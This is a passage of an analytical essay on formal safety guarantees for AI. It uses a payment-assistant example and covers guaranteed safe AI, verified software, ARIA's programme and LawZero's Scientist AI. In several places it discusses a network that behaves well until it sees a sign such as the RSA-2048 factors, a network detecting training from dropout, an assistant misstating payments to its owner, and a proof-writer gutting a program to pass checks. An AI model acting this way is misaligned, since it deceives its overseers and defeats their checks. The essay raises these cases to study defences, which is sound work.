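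There is no formula over a language model's inputs for the property "pays only with the owner's consent." Texts with similar wording can differ in meaning, and texts with different wording can mean the same thing. "Do pay Acme" and "Don't pay Acme" differ by a few letters but have opposite meanings, while "Do pay Acme" and "Yes, settle their bill" share no words but ask for the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that no adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning exists yet. Daggitt's (2025) slides on proofs about systems that contain neural networks break the argument into steps, with only question marks next to the step that links a property of the problem to a property of the network's numerical inputs.

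The company could let another network define consent. A verifier could then show at most that the assistant agrees with that network, which might be fooled by the same forged email. The company could also choose a rule that a program can check, such as "never output a transfer order unless the text contains a valid approval record". That rule is exact, but a proof would have to cover every possible text without such a record, whereas the certificates for GPT-2 covered one text at a time. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them lack a record.

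## Proving limits on what the system does in the world

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never write an unapproved transfer order. But money moves only when other software passes the order to the bank, so the company can prove a limit on what the language model's output can cause without proving anything about the language model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of such approaches guaranteed safe AI. In these approaches, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

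The verifier can check the whole system before release or check each output just before it takes effect. In the second case, for example, the network proposes a payment, which goes through only after the verifier approves it.

### A payment that goes out twice

The three-line routine from the discussion of Rice's theorem provably sends no order without its own signed approval. A customer cares about something slightly different, namely that the bank pays at most once for each approval. To prove that, an engineer has to describe the bank and the connection to it. A simple world model might say:

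- The payment software sends an order, and sends it again if no confirmation arrives within a minute.
- The connection may deliver, delay or lose any message.
- The bank carries out every order it receives and then sends a confirmation.

A verifier would reject this system and give a counterexample in which the connection loses the confirmation of a $40 payment, the software sends the order again, and the bank pays twice.

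Suppose the software now gives each approval a number and writes it on every order based on that approval, while the bank keeps a list of the numbers it has paid. The proof is short:

1. All orders based on one approval carry the same number.
2. When the bank pays the first of them, it adds the number to its list in the same step.
3. It ignores any order whose number is on the list, so it pays at most once per approval.

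This holds for every pattern of lost and delayed messages, because the model allows the connection to behave in any of these ways. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model lists what may happen without giving probabilities, and the verifier has to check every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself amount to an AGI.

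The theorem still depends on the phrase "in the same step". If the bank's computer can crash after paying but before updating its list, the customer may pay twice. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors of this kind. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

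With $\epsilon$ at one in a billion and 10 million payments, this is 99%. Over a year of payments, it falls to about 2.6%. The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not necessarily lead to a wrong payment, but the proof does not guarantee that it is.

One remedy is to approve the system for a limited time, monitor it for signs that the model is wrong, and switch it off if they appear. Switching it off can also do harm, as in a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for a trustworthy backup. For the payment company, that might be a team of clerks who can still pay wages on time.

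Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. For something as complicated as fraud, a language model might write short programs describing how fraudsters behave, and human experts would read and correct them. The experts can check each program's assumptions, but the programs may predict fraud less accurately than a large network that nobody understands.

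### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three grades from each scale.

| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the rule holds in every possible world |
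| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges go by their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the search can stop early and report how much it has not covered. At level 9, the verifier gives a true upper limit on the probability of failure, which is zero if there is a formal proof. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be just a few hundred lines long.

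The proof about double payments scores 10 for its verifier because anyone can read its three steps. Its specification scores only 3 because it covers one narrow property, so a better proof of the same rule would not make the customer any safer.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows quite weak guarantees. Besides a proof or a true upper limit, it accepts an estimate of the limit that becomes correct as computing time grows. Such an estimate could put the limit on wrong payments at 3 in a million after one night of computing and 50 in a million after a year. A company that released its assistant after the first night would then have relied on a number that was far too low.

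Specifications can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can state that a car must not hit anything. Similarly, the company has no formula for consent in an email but can write one for transfers and signed approvals.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This avoids some of the trouble with proxy rewards, where a higher score is always available. But if the company also rewards the assistant for the number of invoices it settles, training will still favour any trick that gets more orders past the check.

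### Consent obtained by deception

Suppose the payment software has been proved to send money only with an unused consent token, an approval signed with the owner's key for that account and amount. A fraudster then writes to say that Acme, a regular supplier, has changed its bank account. The assistant treats the message as genuine and requests the owner's approval to send $8,000 to the new account. The owner believes the message and signs. The software sends the fraudster the money, and the theorem still holds because the owner signed the approval.

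The company could include the owner in the world model. If the model allows owners to sign anything they receive, the claim "owners pay only the people they mean to pay" is false, and the verifier will return the Acme fraud as a counterexample. If the model assumes that owners never sign a fraudulent request, the proof succeeds only because that assumption rules out the fraud.

A rule that protects even an owner who signs everything would be more useful. The software could limit transfers to a combined $500 a day for all accounts that the owner first paid less than 30 days ago. An engineer can prove that the software enforces this limit whatever the owner signs. The fraudster then gets at most $500 on the first day and $15,000 over 30 days, during which the real Acme will probably ask where its money is. The drawback is that an honest new supplier with an $8,000 invoice has to wait or go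 through a slower check.

The assistant itself might also deceive the owner. If it writes the text on the approval screen, it could describe an $8,000 payment as $80. The company can prevent this by having the signing device display the account and amount directly from the data it is about to sign. The company can also prove that the device does this. But such a proof doesn't prevent the assistant from convincing the owner that the account belongs to Acme when it doesn't.

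An AI affects the world through what it tells people, and limits on this are hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what a network believes.

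### Hardware that checks before it acts

The proof about the payment software assumes that no other program can send money. An intruder who copies the company's banking key from its server can bypass the software and send payment orders directly. The company could prevent this by keeping the key in a chip that never reveals it and signs an order only after checking the owner's token.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro use the term provable contract for such a device, which is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They add provable meta-contracts, which control how anyone may create or change other contracts. For the payment chip, a meta-contract might accept a new rule only if three of five directors sign it. Without a meta-contract, an intruder could install a rule that approves everything.

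Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the same idea to the computers that run AI. They imagine graphics processors that run only proof-carrying code, under a worldwide industry standard. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, so the recipient need not trust its author. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the processors, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

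In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make its DNA and releases it from drones. The design program, the processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety. If each check missed 1% of attacks and the four failed independently, only one attack in 100 million would get past them all. But if all four relied on the same incomplete definition of "safe for humans", an attack that exploited the gap would pass every check.

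The hardware also matters for agreements between rivals. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that parties who distrust each other can both check a certificate, and compare this with nuclear treaties that depended on inspections. Compliant processors would still have to establish that a rival is running the certified program, because the certificate shows only that the program meets a specification.

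A standard for new processors does not affect those already sold, or factories that ignore it. Someone can download a model and run it on an old machine without any checks. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no AI can do what is provably impossible holds only for hardware that meets the specification. Getting everyone to use such hardware is a political task that the proof does not help with.

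### What AI-written proofs have changed

*Provably safe systems* divides producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called the last two steps the really hard ones. The history of seL4, an operating-system core, supports their view. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

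In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) predicted that AI would change this. Language models often write nonsense, but that matters little here, he explains, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported the project with the company Theorem that produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Nobody wrote new specifications for them. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random data to a piece of software and watch for crashes. Each test has a harness, a small program that passes the data to the library. The project turned 239 harnesses into theorems as follows:

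1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. Software joins this program to formal models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement for Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's small core checks it.
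4. If Claude finds a real bug instead, it changes the library, and the process starts again with the corrected version.

The theorem is that the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this. Lim and colleagues report that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

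EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Generating such proofs still takes many tokens, and Lim and colleagues list reducing that number among the improvements needed. The comparison with seL4's twenty person-years also overstates the AI's achievement, because seL4's developers proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new theorems concern only crashes and failed checks.

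The machine model covers only programs that do one thing at a time, contain all their own code and have a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that it omits errors from parallel threads, from code loaded while the program runs and from hardware that misbehaves. Most servers also use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

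The theorems also guarantee less about a library than its users might think. Lim and colleagues constructed a small example, a library that lets a program open some stored data, read pieces of it and close it again. Before each read, the library should check how much data is left, but it checks the total size instead. If there are 64 bytes and a program reads 40 and then another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. On a payment server, those bytes could belong to another customer. The harness reads only once, so it provably never crashes even though the library has this bug.

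A harness for the payment software could have the same flaw. If it submits one payment and stops, a proof about it can't show whether an approval can be used twice. Lim and colleagues therefore propose verification harnesses, which can turn their input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. AI agents work out the rules from the library's code and documentation. The researchers have published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, which will be harder to complete because the prover has to deal with sequences of any length and with everything the library stores between calls.

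Lim and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. In the terms of *Provably safe systems*, AI has made the fourth step much less work, and the second now limits progress. AI can help with the second step too. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a system in which language models write both specifications and proofs for C software, and people judge whether the specifications match the intended requirements. The system established memory safety for all 259 functions selected from seven cases, and in two of those cases it also proved that the code does what its specification requires. Estimated human review time ranged from ten minutes to eight hours per case.

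In a few cases, Anthropic also went beyond proving that code doesn't crash. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the data-compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Even here, the link between the formal account and real Python rested on testing. The project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and real Python, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

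Faults can also lie in the software beneath what a proof covers. *log who watches the watchers*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the same kind of compression software. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes outside its allotted memory. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the support software that runs programs written in Lean.

These advances make it affordable for the payment company to verify its approval routine and probably much of the ordinary software around it. They do not make the network itself any easier to verify, and they do not stop an owner who believes the Acme letter from signing it.

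### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Software is the easiest part of the world to describe exactly. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal guarantees for AI in the physical world, argues that nobody has complete enough rules for physics or biology, or enough data on the initial conditions, to derive such guarantees. He also says that a proof about a design does not cover the hardware that someone actually builds. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, address all of these points.

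They answer that current physical theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, makes no difference to any existing AI system. A verifier could prove that a system is safe according to those theories and that it never leaves the domain where the theories hold. They admit that the computation would be immense, and suggest building the model in layers, the way physicists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

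Biology is much harder, and whether Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection about unknown biology succeeds depends on the specification. The objection applies fully to any demand for proof that a biochemical design is safe for humans, since a model can't include the effects of a molecule whose function nobody knows. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest aim, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program can enforce this by comparing each order with a list of those pathogens. The proof then contains no biology. It relies on the knowledge of the experts who wrote the list, so the machine gives no protection against a pathogen they left out.

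Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by keeping several theories of harm, as the cautious oracle does. This accounts only for doubts that someone has thought of. A harmful mechanism missing from all the theories adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is.

They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible in a world too chaotic to model. If such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model is too. This answers the claim that the world is unpredictable in principle, but building the model could still be difficult in practice. The defender's model has to cover every route an attacker could take to its goal, while the attacker needs to understand only one. The AI's own understanding might also be stored in a network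 that no person can audit.

Their last general reply is that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, but strategies differ in which beliefs they need. A test on a million real payments relies on the assumption that tomorrow's payments will resemble today's, but it needs no theory of how fraud works, because the fraud is already in the sample. A proof from a world model can cover a kind of fraud that has not happened yet, provided the model allows for it.

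Even with perfect physics, a proof still depends on initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. People have to infer these facts from data and allow cautiously for what they don't know. In the payment example, the initial conditions include who holds each owner's key. A proof that assumes every owner holds their own key does not apply to customers whose keys a thief has copied. To be 95% confident that fewer than one key in 100,000 is in the wrong hands, the company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen owners and find no theft. The guarantee for the whole system therefore has the same statistical limits as any other test, however rigorous the software proof is.

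Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines, which also gives some support to Dickson's point about hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to start from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each proved from physics to meet its specification. A protocol would guarantee that any tampering is detected, and a device could erase its secret keys as soon as it detected an intrusion, which would make the payment chip useless to a thief who opened it.

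The guarantee covers only forms of tampering that the physical model includes. Someone also has to check that the factory built the chip to the verified design, which takes inspection as well as mathematics. Chip makers are still some way from such proofs. They formally verify parts such as arithmetic units but rely on simulation for complete designs.

A company can reduce its dependence on any one device by requiring two chips from different makers to approve each payment. If each chip wrongly approves one bad order in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will approve the same bad order once in a million. Faults introduced by the two factories may well be independent, but errors in the specification are not, because both makers would build them in.

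### ARIA changes course

The largest practical question about guaranteed safe AI is which parts to build first, and the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its answer. Under David "davidad" Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally had one group of researchers developing mathematical tools and planned to fund a dedicated team to build specialised AI that could use them. The tools were mainly meant to provide assurance about physical equipment controlled by software (cyber-physical systems).

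In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in late November 2025, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. Over the previous year, each new leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's help, so a team working on those skills seemed much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

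Anthropic's proofs, eleven months later, support at least part of this forecast. Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote proofs on a scale that nobody had attempted by hand. The proofs do not test the other skills the original plan would have needed, such as building accurate models of power stations or of people.

ARIA focused on the tools instead and widened their intended uses to include software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents whose work people can audit. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may pass between a computer and the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once travelled along dedicated wires, and capable AI gives more people the means to attack them. He cited a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which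 had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure.

He turned to information technology for two reasons. First, if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and software produces results much faster than physical equipment. Second, as AI systems take on longer research tasks by themselves, people will need better tools to oversee the work.

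ARIA also plans to release the tools openly so that AI companies can use them in training. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to fool than a set of tests, because the AI has to show that its code is correct in every case. That is true of the proof, but the AI can still exploit the specification or the program. For example, a model that must prove that a program never crashes can rewrite the program so that it does almost nothing. To guard against this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the libraries and audited every one.

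The firewall suits formal proof because its specification concerns messages and permissions, which engineers can define exactly. It would protect a power grid from an AI that tries to break in. But if the grid's operator has allowed an AI to send commands, the firewall will correctly let them through, and someone still has to prove the commands are safe.

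## Checking whether a proof for one design applies to another

The proofs about the imitator and the cautious oracle apply to systems that keep exact weights on an explicit list of hypotheses. The payment assistant is a large neural network trained by gradient descent, and nobody can extract such a list from its parameters. A company that cites one of these theorems has to show that its network meets the assumptions, or that it approximates the ideal system closely enough to keep the relevant property.

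### Meeting the assumptions or coming close

Some theorems assume nothing about the design. The rule of three requires only a finished system and independent test cases. The proof about the three-line payment routine holds whether a Bayesian agent, a neural network or a human clerk proposes the payments. But the proof of the oracle's theorem works only if the oracle updates its weights by Bayes' rule, because it tracks the weight of the true theory from one observation to the next. A network that keeps no weights on theories doesn't meet that assumption.

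A guarantee proved for an oracle can also hold for a network that approximates it closely. Suppose the network's estimate of the probability of harm is within 1 percentage point of the oracle's for every payment. The oracle's estimate is never below the true probability, so the network's estimate plus 1 point isn't either. A guardrail meant to stop payments with more than a 5% chance of harm can therefore keep its guarantee by blocking every payment whose network estimate is above 4%, though it will reject a few more honest payments than it would with the oracle.

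An average error of 0.1 points would not be enough, though it is ten times smaller. The network could match the oracle exactly on 99.9% of payments and report 0% instead of 100% on the rest. The guardrail would then let through 10,000 dangerous payments a day, and fraudsters would search for the payments it misses. A limit on average harm would still hold almost unchanged, but a limit on the harm from every payment would not. Since training and testing mostly give evidence about averages, worst-case guarantees are the hardest to carry over.

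Theorems about agents also tend to assume that the agent affects the world only through its official outputs. Kosoy's guarantees cover only those outputs, but a real program might also exploit a bug in the operating system. To guard against this, she has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, though computing this way is extremely slow.

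### Ten networks with the same mistake

Suppose a rule gives a reward only when ten models of the owner all agree that the owner consented. If one of the ten is always right, the rule never gives a reward without consent, however often the other nine are wrong. The imitation method of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda relies on the same idea.

The company could replace the ten models with ten networks, trained on the same past payments from different random starting points. In this example, each network wrongly approves one request in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would approve the same bad request with probability $10^{-30}$, and the company could expect this never to happen. But all ten may have learned the same wrong rule, such as trusting any reply from the owner's usual email address. If automatic holiday replies make up one request in a thousand, all ten networks approve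 every one of them, and the company makes 10,000 wrong payments a day, as many as with a single network.

Partial overlap between the networks' mistakes is nearly as bad. Each network makes 10,000 mistakes a day, so to keep wrong payments down to one a day, the ten networks can have only one of those mistakes in common.

In an online discussion of the imitation method, one participant hoped that training networks repeatedly from random starting points would produce something like the list of leading models that the theorem needs. A critic replied that there is strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly and may become more alike as they grow.

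The company can measure how often all ten networks fail together. A million tests without a joint failure would limit that rate to 3 in a million, but a single network that passed a million tests would have the same limit. The consensus theorem adds something only if the company can show that at least one of the ten is always right without knowing which, because otherwise it could use that network alone.

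### One network that learns when to ask

The same discussion considered training a single network to be cautious. It would practise in synthetic worlds, where the programmers know the true probability $q_i$ of each outcome. At each step the network can ask a person, for a reward of 0, or predict probabilities $p_i$, for a reward of

$$1-(1-a)\max_i\frac{p_i+b}{q_i+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small constants. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A network that puts the chance of consent at 90% when it is really 0.1% gets about −73. Asking is the better choice whenever the network would otherwise overstate some outcome by more than roughly 11%.

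The critic objected that training on this reward doesn't guarantee that the network pursues it. In the consensus method, the true model has to approve every action, but a single network has no such check. The defender answered that you can compare the network's score with the theoretical optimum and with the score for always asking. If its score is close to the optimum, the network hardly ever makes a bad prediction in the synthetic worlds, whatever it is pursuing.

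This reply swaps the theorem for a statistical test, and the test has a price. Let $f$ be the network's average probability of failure over the synthetic worlds, and $w$ the probability of drawing a world just like the real one. The real world contributes at least $w$ times its own failure probability to the average, so

$$f_{\text{real}}\le\frac{f}{w}.$$

If a million synthetic worlds are tested without a failure, $f$ is at most 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. If $w$ is one in a million, the limit for the real world is 300%, which is vacuous. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 million worlds without a failure, each run for as long as the assistant will be in use. If the real world is not on the list, the test sets no limit for it.

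The critic was more worried about a network that behaves well until it sees a sign that training is over. It might wait for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its trainers cannot factor. Since they cannot show it the factors, they cannot test during training what it would do on seeing them. The defender replied that a network trained only on synthetic worlds would know nothing about such signs. The critic doubted that such a network could compete with systems that learn from real text, as today's assistants do.

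Developers often switch off random neurons during training, a technique called dropout, and sometimes add a different kind of noise when the system is in use. Researchers at LawZero, the Montreal organisation behind the Scientist AI project, discuss whether a network could detect from this difference alone that it is in training, even with synthetic data.

### What a computer the size of Jupiter can teach

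Nate Soares had a different reason to think that theory about ideal systems helps with real ones. In his 2015 post for MIRI, he looked for problems that people could not solve even with a computer the size of Jupiter. His example was writing a program that makes as much diamond as possible.

Unlimited computing power already solves some tasks in principle. Suppose a box displays pictures and questions about them, then grades the answers. A program could try every possible program up to some length as an explanation of the box, discard those that contradict what the box has done, and give the answers with the best predicted score, giving more weight to the predictions of simpler explanations. But this method uses the explanations only to predict scores. If the program could open the real box, its best plan would probably be to change the score directly. A program meant to make diamonds would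 have to find the carbon atoms within its explanation of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer with unlimited power.

Soares argued that solving problems like this one produces concepts that later designers can use, whatever kind of AI they build. One of his two precedents was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a program that would play perfect chess by searching the full tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later and didn't search it all either, but its designers needed the idea of such a tree and of searching it. Soares's other precedent was Pearl's networks of probabilities.

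Jacob Cannell replied in the comments on the MIRI post that if the brain is efficient, successful AGI will probably be artificial brains, and the most interesting solutions would then be too complex to analyse formally. He asked whether MIRI's theory would cover artificial brains, and if not, which kinds of AI it was for. He also thought that assuming unlimited computing power could mislead researchers. The practical way to simulate an enormous universe is to compute only the parts that someone looks at, and researchers who assume they can compute everything have no reason to discover that.

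Developers have since built large neural networks, as Cannell expected, although these resemble brains only loosely. Another participant in the debate had written that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI made of deep networks was imminent. In 2025, a reader called this remark "deeply ironic".

Soares has a good case that concepts carry over from one design to another. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in a 2016 match, combined neural networks with a search through a tree of moves. The cross-entropy loss that trains language models comes from probability theory. But the guarantees did not carry over. Shannon's program could never lose a game that perfect play would save, whereas AlphaGo lost one of the five games in its match. Anyone who wants a safety proof needs the guarantee to carry over too, and Shannon's program is not a precedent for that.

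Cannell's point about complexity also has an exception. The generalisation bound for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model required only its training loss and compressed file size, not an understanding of how the model worked. Cannell's point is much closer to the truth for properties such as "never pays without consent", which depend on what the network does with particular inputs.

### The odds that the theory applies

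A year later, Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* to experts who had assessed MIRI's papers for a possible funder. One reviewer thought that obstacles like Löb's theorem would not affect real AI systems, because those systems reason by heuristics rather than by proving theorems. Soares answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work very well either.

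That argument for carrying over an impossibility result faces the same difficulty as an argument for carrying over a guarantee. An approximation can lack the feature that made the ideal system fail. Rice's theorem, for example, does not rule out a scanner that answers "unsure" about some programs and is right about all the others. Soares partly conceded this. He noted that people trust their own reasoning most of the time, and MIRI was looking for probabilistic methods that avoid the paradoxes. He also agreed with a reviewer that nobody was likely to prove strong claims about the AI systems people build. He argued that the theory would help designers understand how a system reasons.

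The funder, Open Philanthropy, was sceptical. In 2017 the person who led its work on technical AI safety assessed MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", which sought complete and principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and decide. The reviewer estimated a 25% chance, written with a question mark, that such descriptions would apply to advanced AI. After allowing for how few AI researchers supported the work, the reviewer estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version would help significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about 10% when other research was taken into account.

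The main reason was that the assessor had found no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. The best-known such description, AIXI, describes an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Two accomplished researchers said AIXI had inspired them, but that falls far short of showing that it applies to real systems. The assessor also thought that practical approximations might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive, but admitted having gathered no evidence about this.

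Much of the 25% estimate came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so by the assessor's reasoning the estimate should now be lower. However, it concerns MIRI's programme and has little bearing on theorems that assume nothing about the design.

### Whether strong guarantees exist at human level

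Kosoy's programme can still apply if future AI is not an ideal Bayesian agent, because researchers can use such an agent as a benchmark and try to prove how close another algorithm comes to it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suspects that no strong guarantee of this kind exists for learning algorithms as capable as people.

Byrnes's reason is that such an algorithm has to come up with concepts nobody gave it. For example, it might have to discover informational entropy in a world where no human has thought of it. He expects this to require a process that directs its own attention, makes plans and learns which thoughts are useful. Such a process could work out that it will understand more if nobody switches it off. To prove that it performs well, one would first have to prove that it is trying to do what its designers want. That proof would already solve the alignment problem,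 leaving little need for the bound on performance.

Kosoy finds this circular because, in her view, a proof that the process is aligned is itself a performance guarantee. She points to brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful learning algorithms exist. Since no algorithm can learn everything, these must be good at learning some class of hypotheses, and mathematicians can try to describe that class. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep ones, has average regret that shrinks to zero under some natural prior. Researchers don't yet know which prior, or how fast the regret shrinks. One lead is a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks can learn whatever a similar network with sufficiently smooth neurons can express.

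This claim depends mostly on which priors count as "natural". An assistant that pays every request has zero regret under a prior in which every owner always consents, so a result that relies on a prior chosen to fit the algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm is safe. The company would need a prior that mathematicians can describe without mentioning the algorithm, and that gives reasonable weight to worlds with forged invoices and stolen phones. It would also need to know how quickly regret shrinks, because even a true guarantee is useless if regret starts to shrink only after a thousand years of payments.

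Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove a bound tight enough to rule out a network that performs well for years and then acts against its owners. Such a network has very low average regret until it acts. The success of deep learning is good evidence that networks do well on many tasks people care about, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can prove such a bound.

### Building the provable design

Developers can try to build a system that satisfies a theorem's assumptions instead of carrying the theorem over to existing networks. ARIA gave up its plan to fund a team for specialised AI, but another project is under way. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its design, Scientist AI, would predict what is true without wanting anything. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer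 to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) says it is meant to watch, judge and block the models companies already run.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building on existing language models in the short term and constructing a model from first principles in the long term. The long-term model would weigh causal hypotheses about the world, as the cautious oracle does. Exact calculation can be intractable, so a neural network would approximate the answers and become more accurate with more computing power.

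Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in detail and gave a formal argument that it is safe. It works in three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that claims are distinct from facts. An email that says "the owner has agreed" becomes "the supplier wrote on 3 May that the owner had agreed". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts.
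2. A network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable a statement is given all these records. To explain the email, it has to consider whether the owner really agreed.
3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

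Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, the company could not keep the version whose predictions led to the fewest customer complaints, because that would favour predictions that influence customers over predictions that are true. It could still record the complaints and use them as ordinary data for a later training run.

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit even behind the guardrail. Sort all Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the parameters are random, before training. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

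$$\Pr[\text{the Predictor is dangerous}]\le C\,R.$$

The proof takes two lines. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most $R$ before training and at most $C$ times as large afterward, so it ends up at most $CR$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $CR$. If $R$ is one in a billion, the bound is one in a million when $C$ is 1,000 and 100% when $C$ is a billion.

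The conclusion therefore depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but measure neither. They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the Predictor underestimates the danger in 40 particular answers. If each error had an independent chance of one half, a random Predictor would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of making all 40. But the ten networks that relied on the usual email address show why errors may not be independent. If one mistaken rule governs all 40 answers, that single mistake is enough to produce all 40 errors.

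As for $C$, they argue that training does not systematically favour dangerous Predictors when no reward depends on consequences. That removes one important cause, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for instance if the mistaken rule is easier to learn than the correct one. They acknowledge this and argue that the effect will be limited.

### Whether Scientist AI keeps the assumptions

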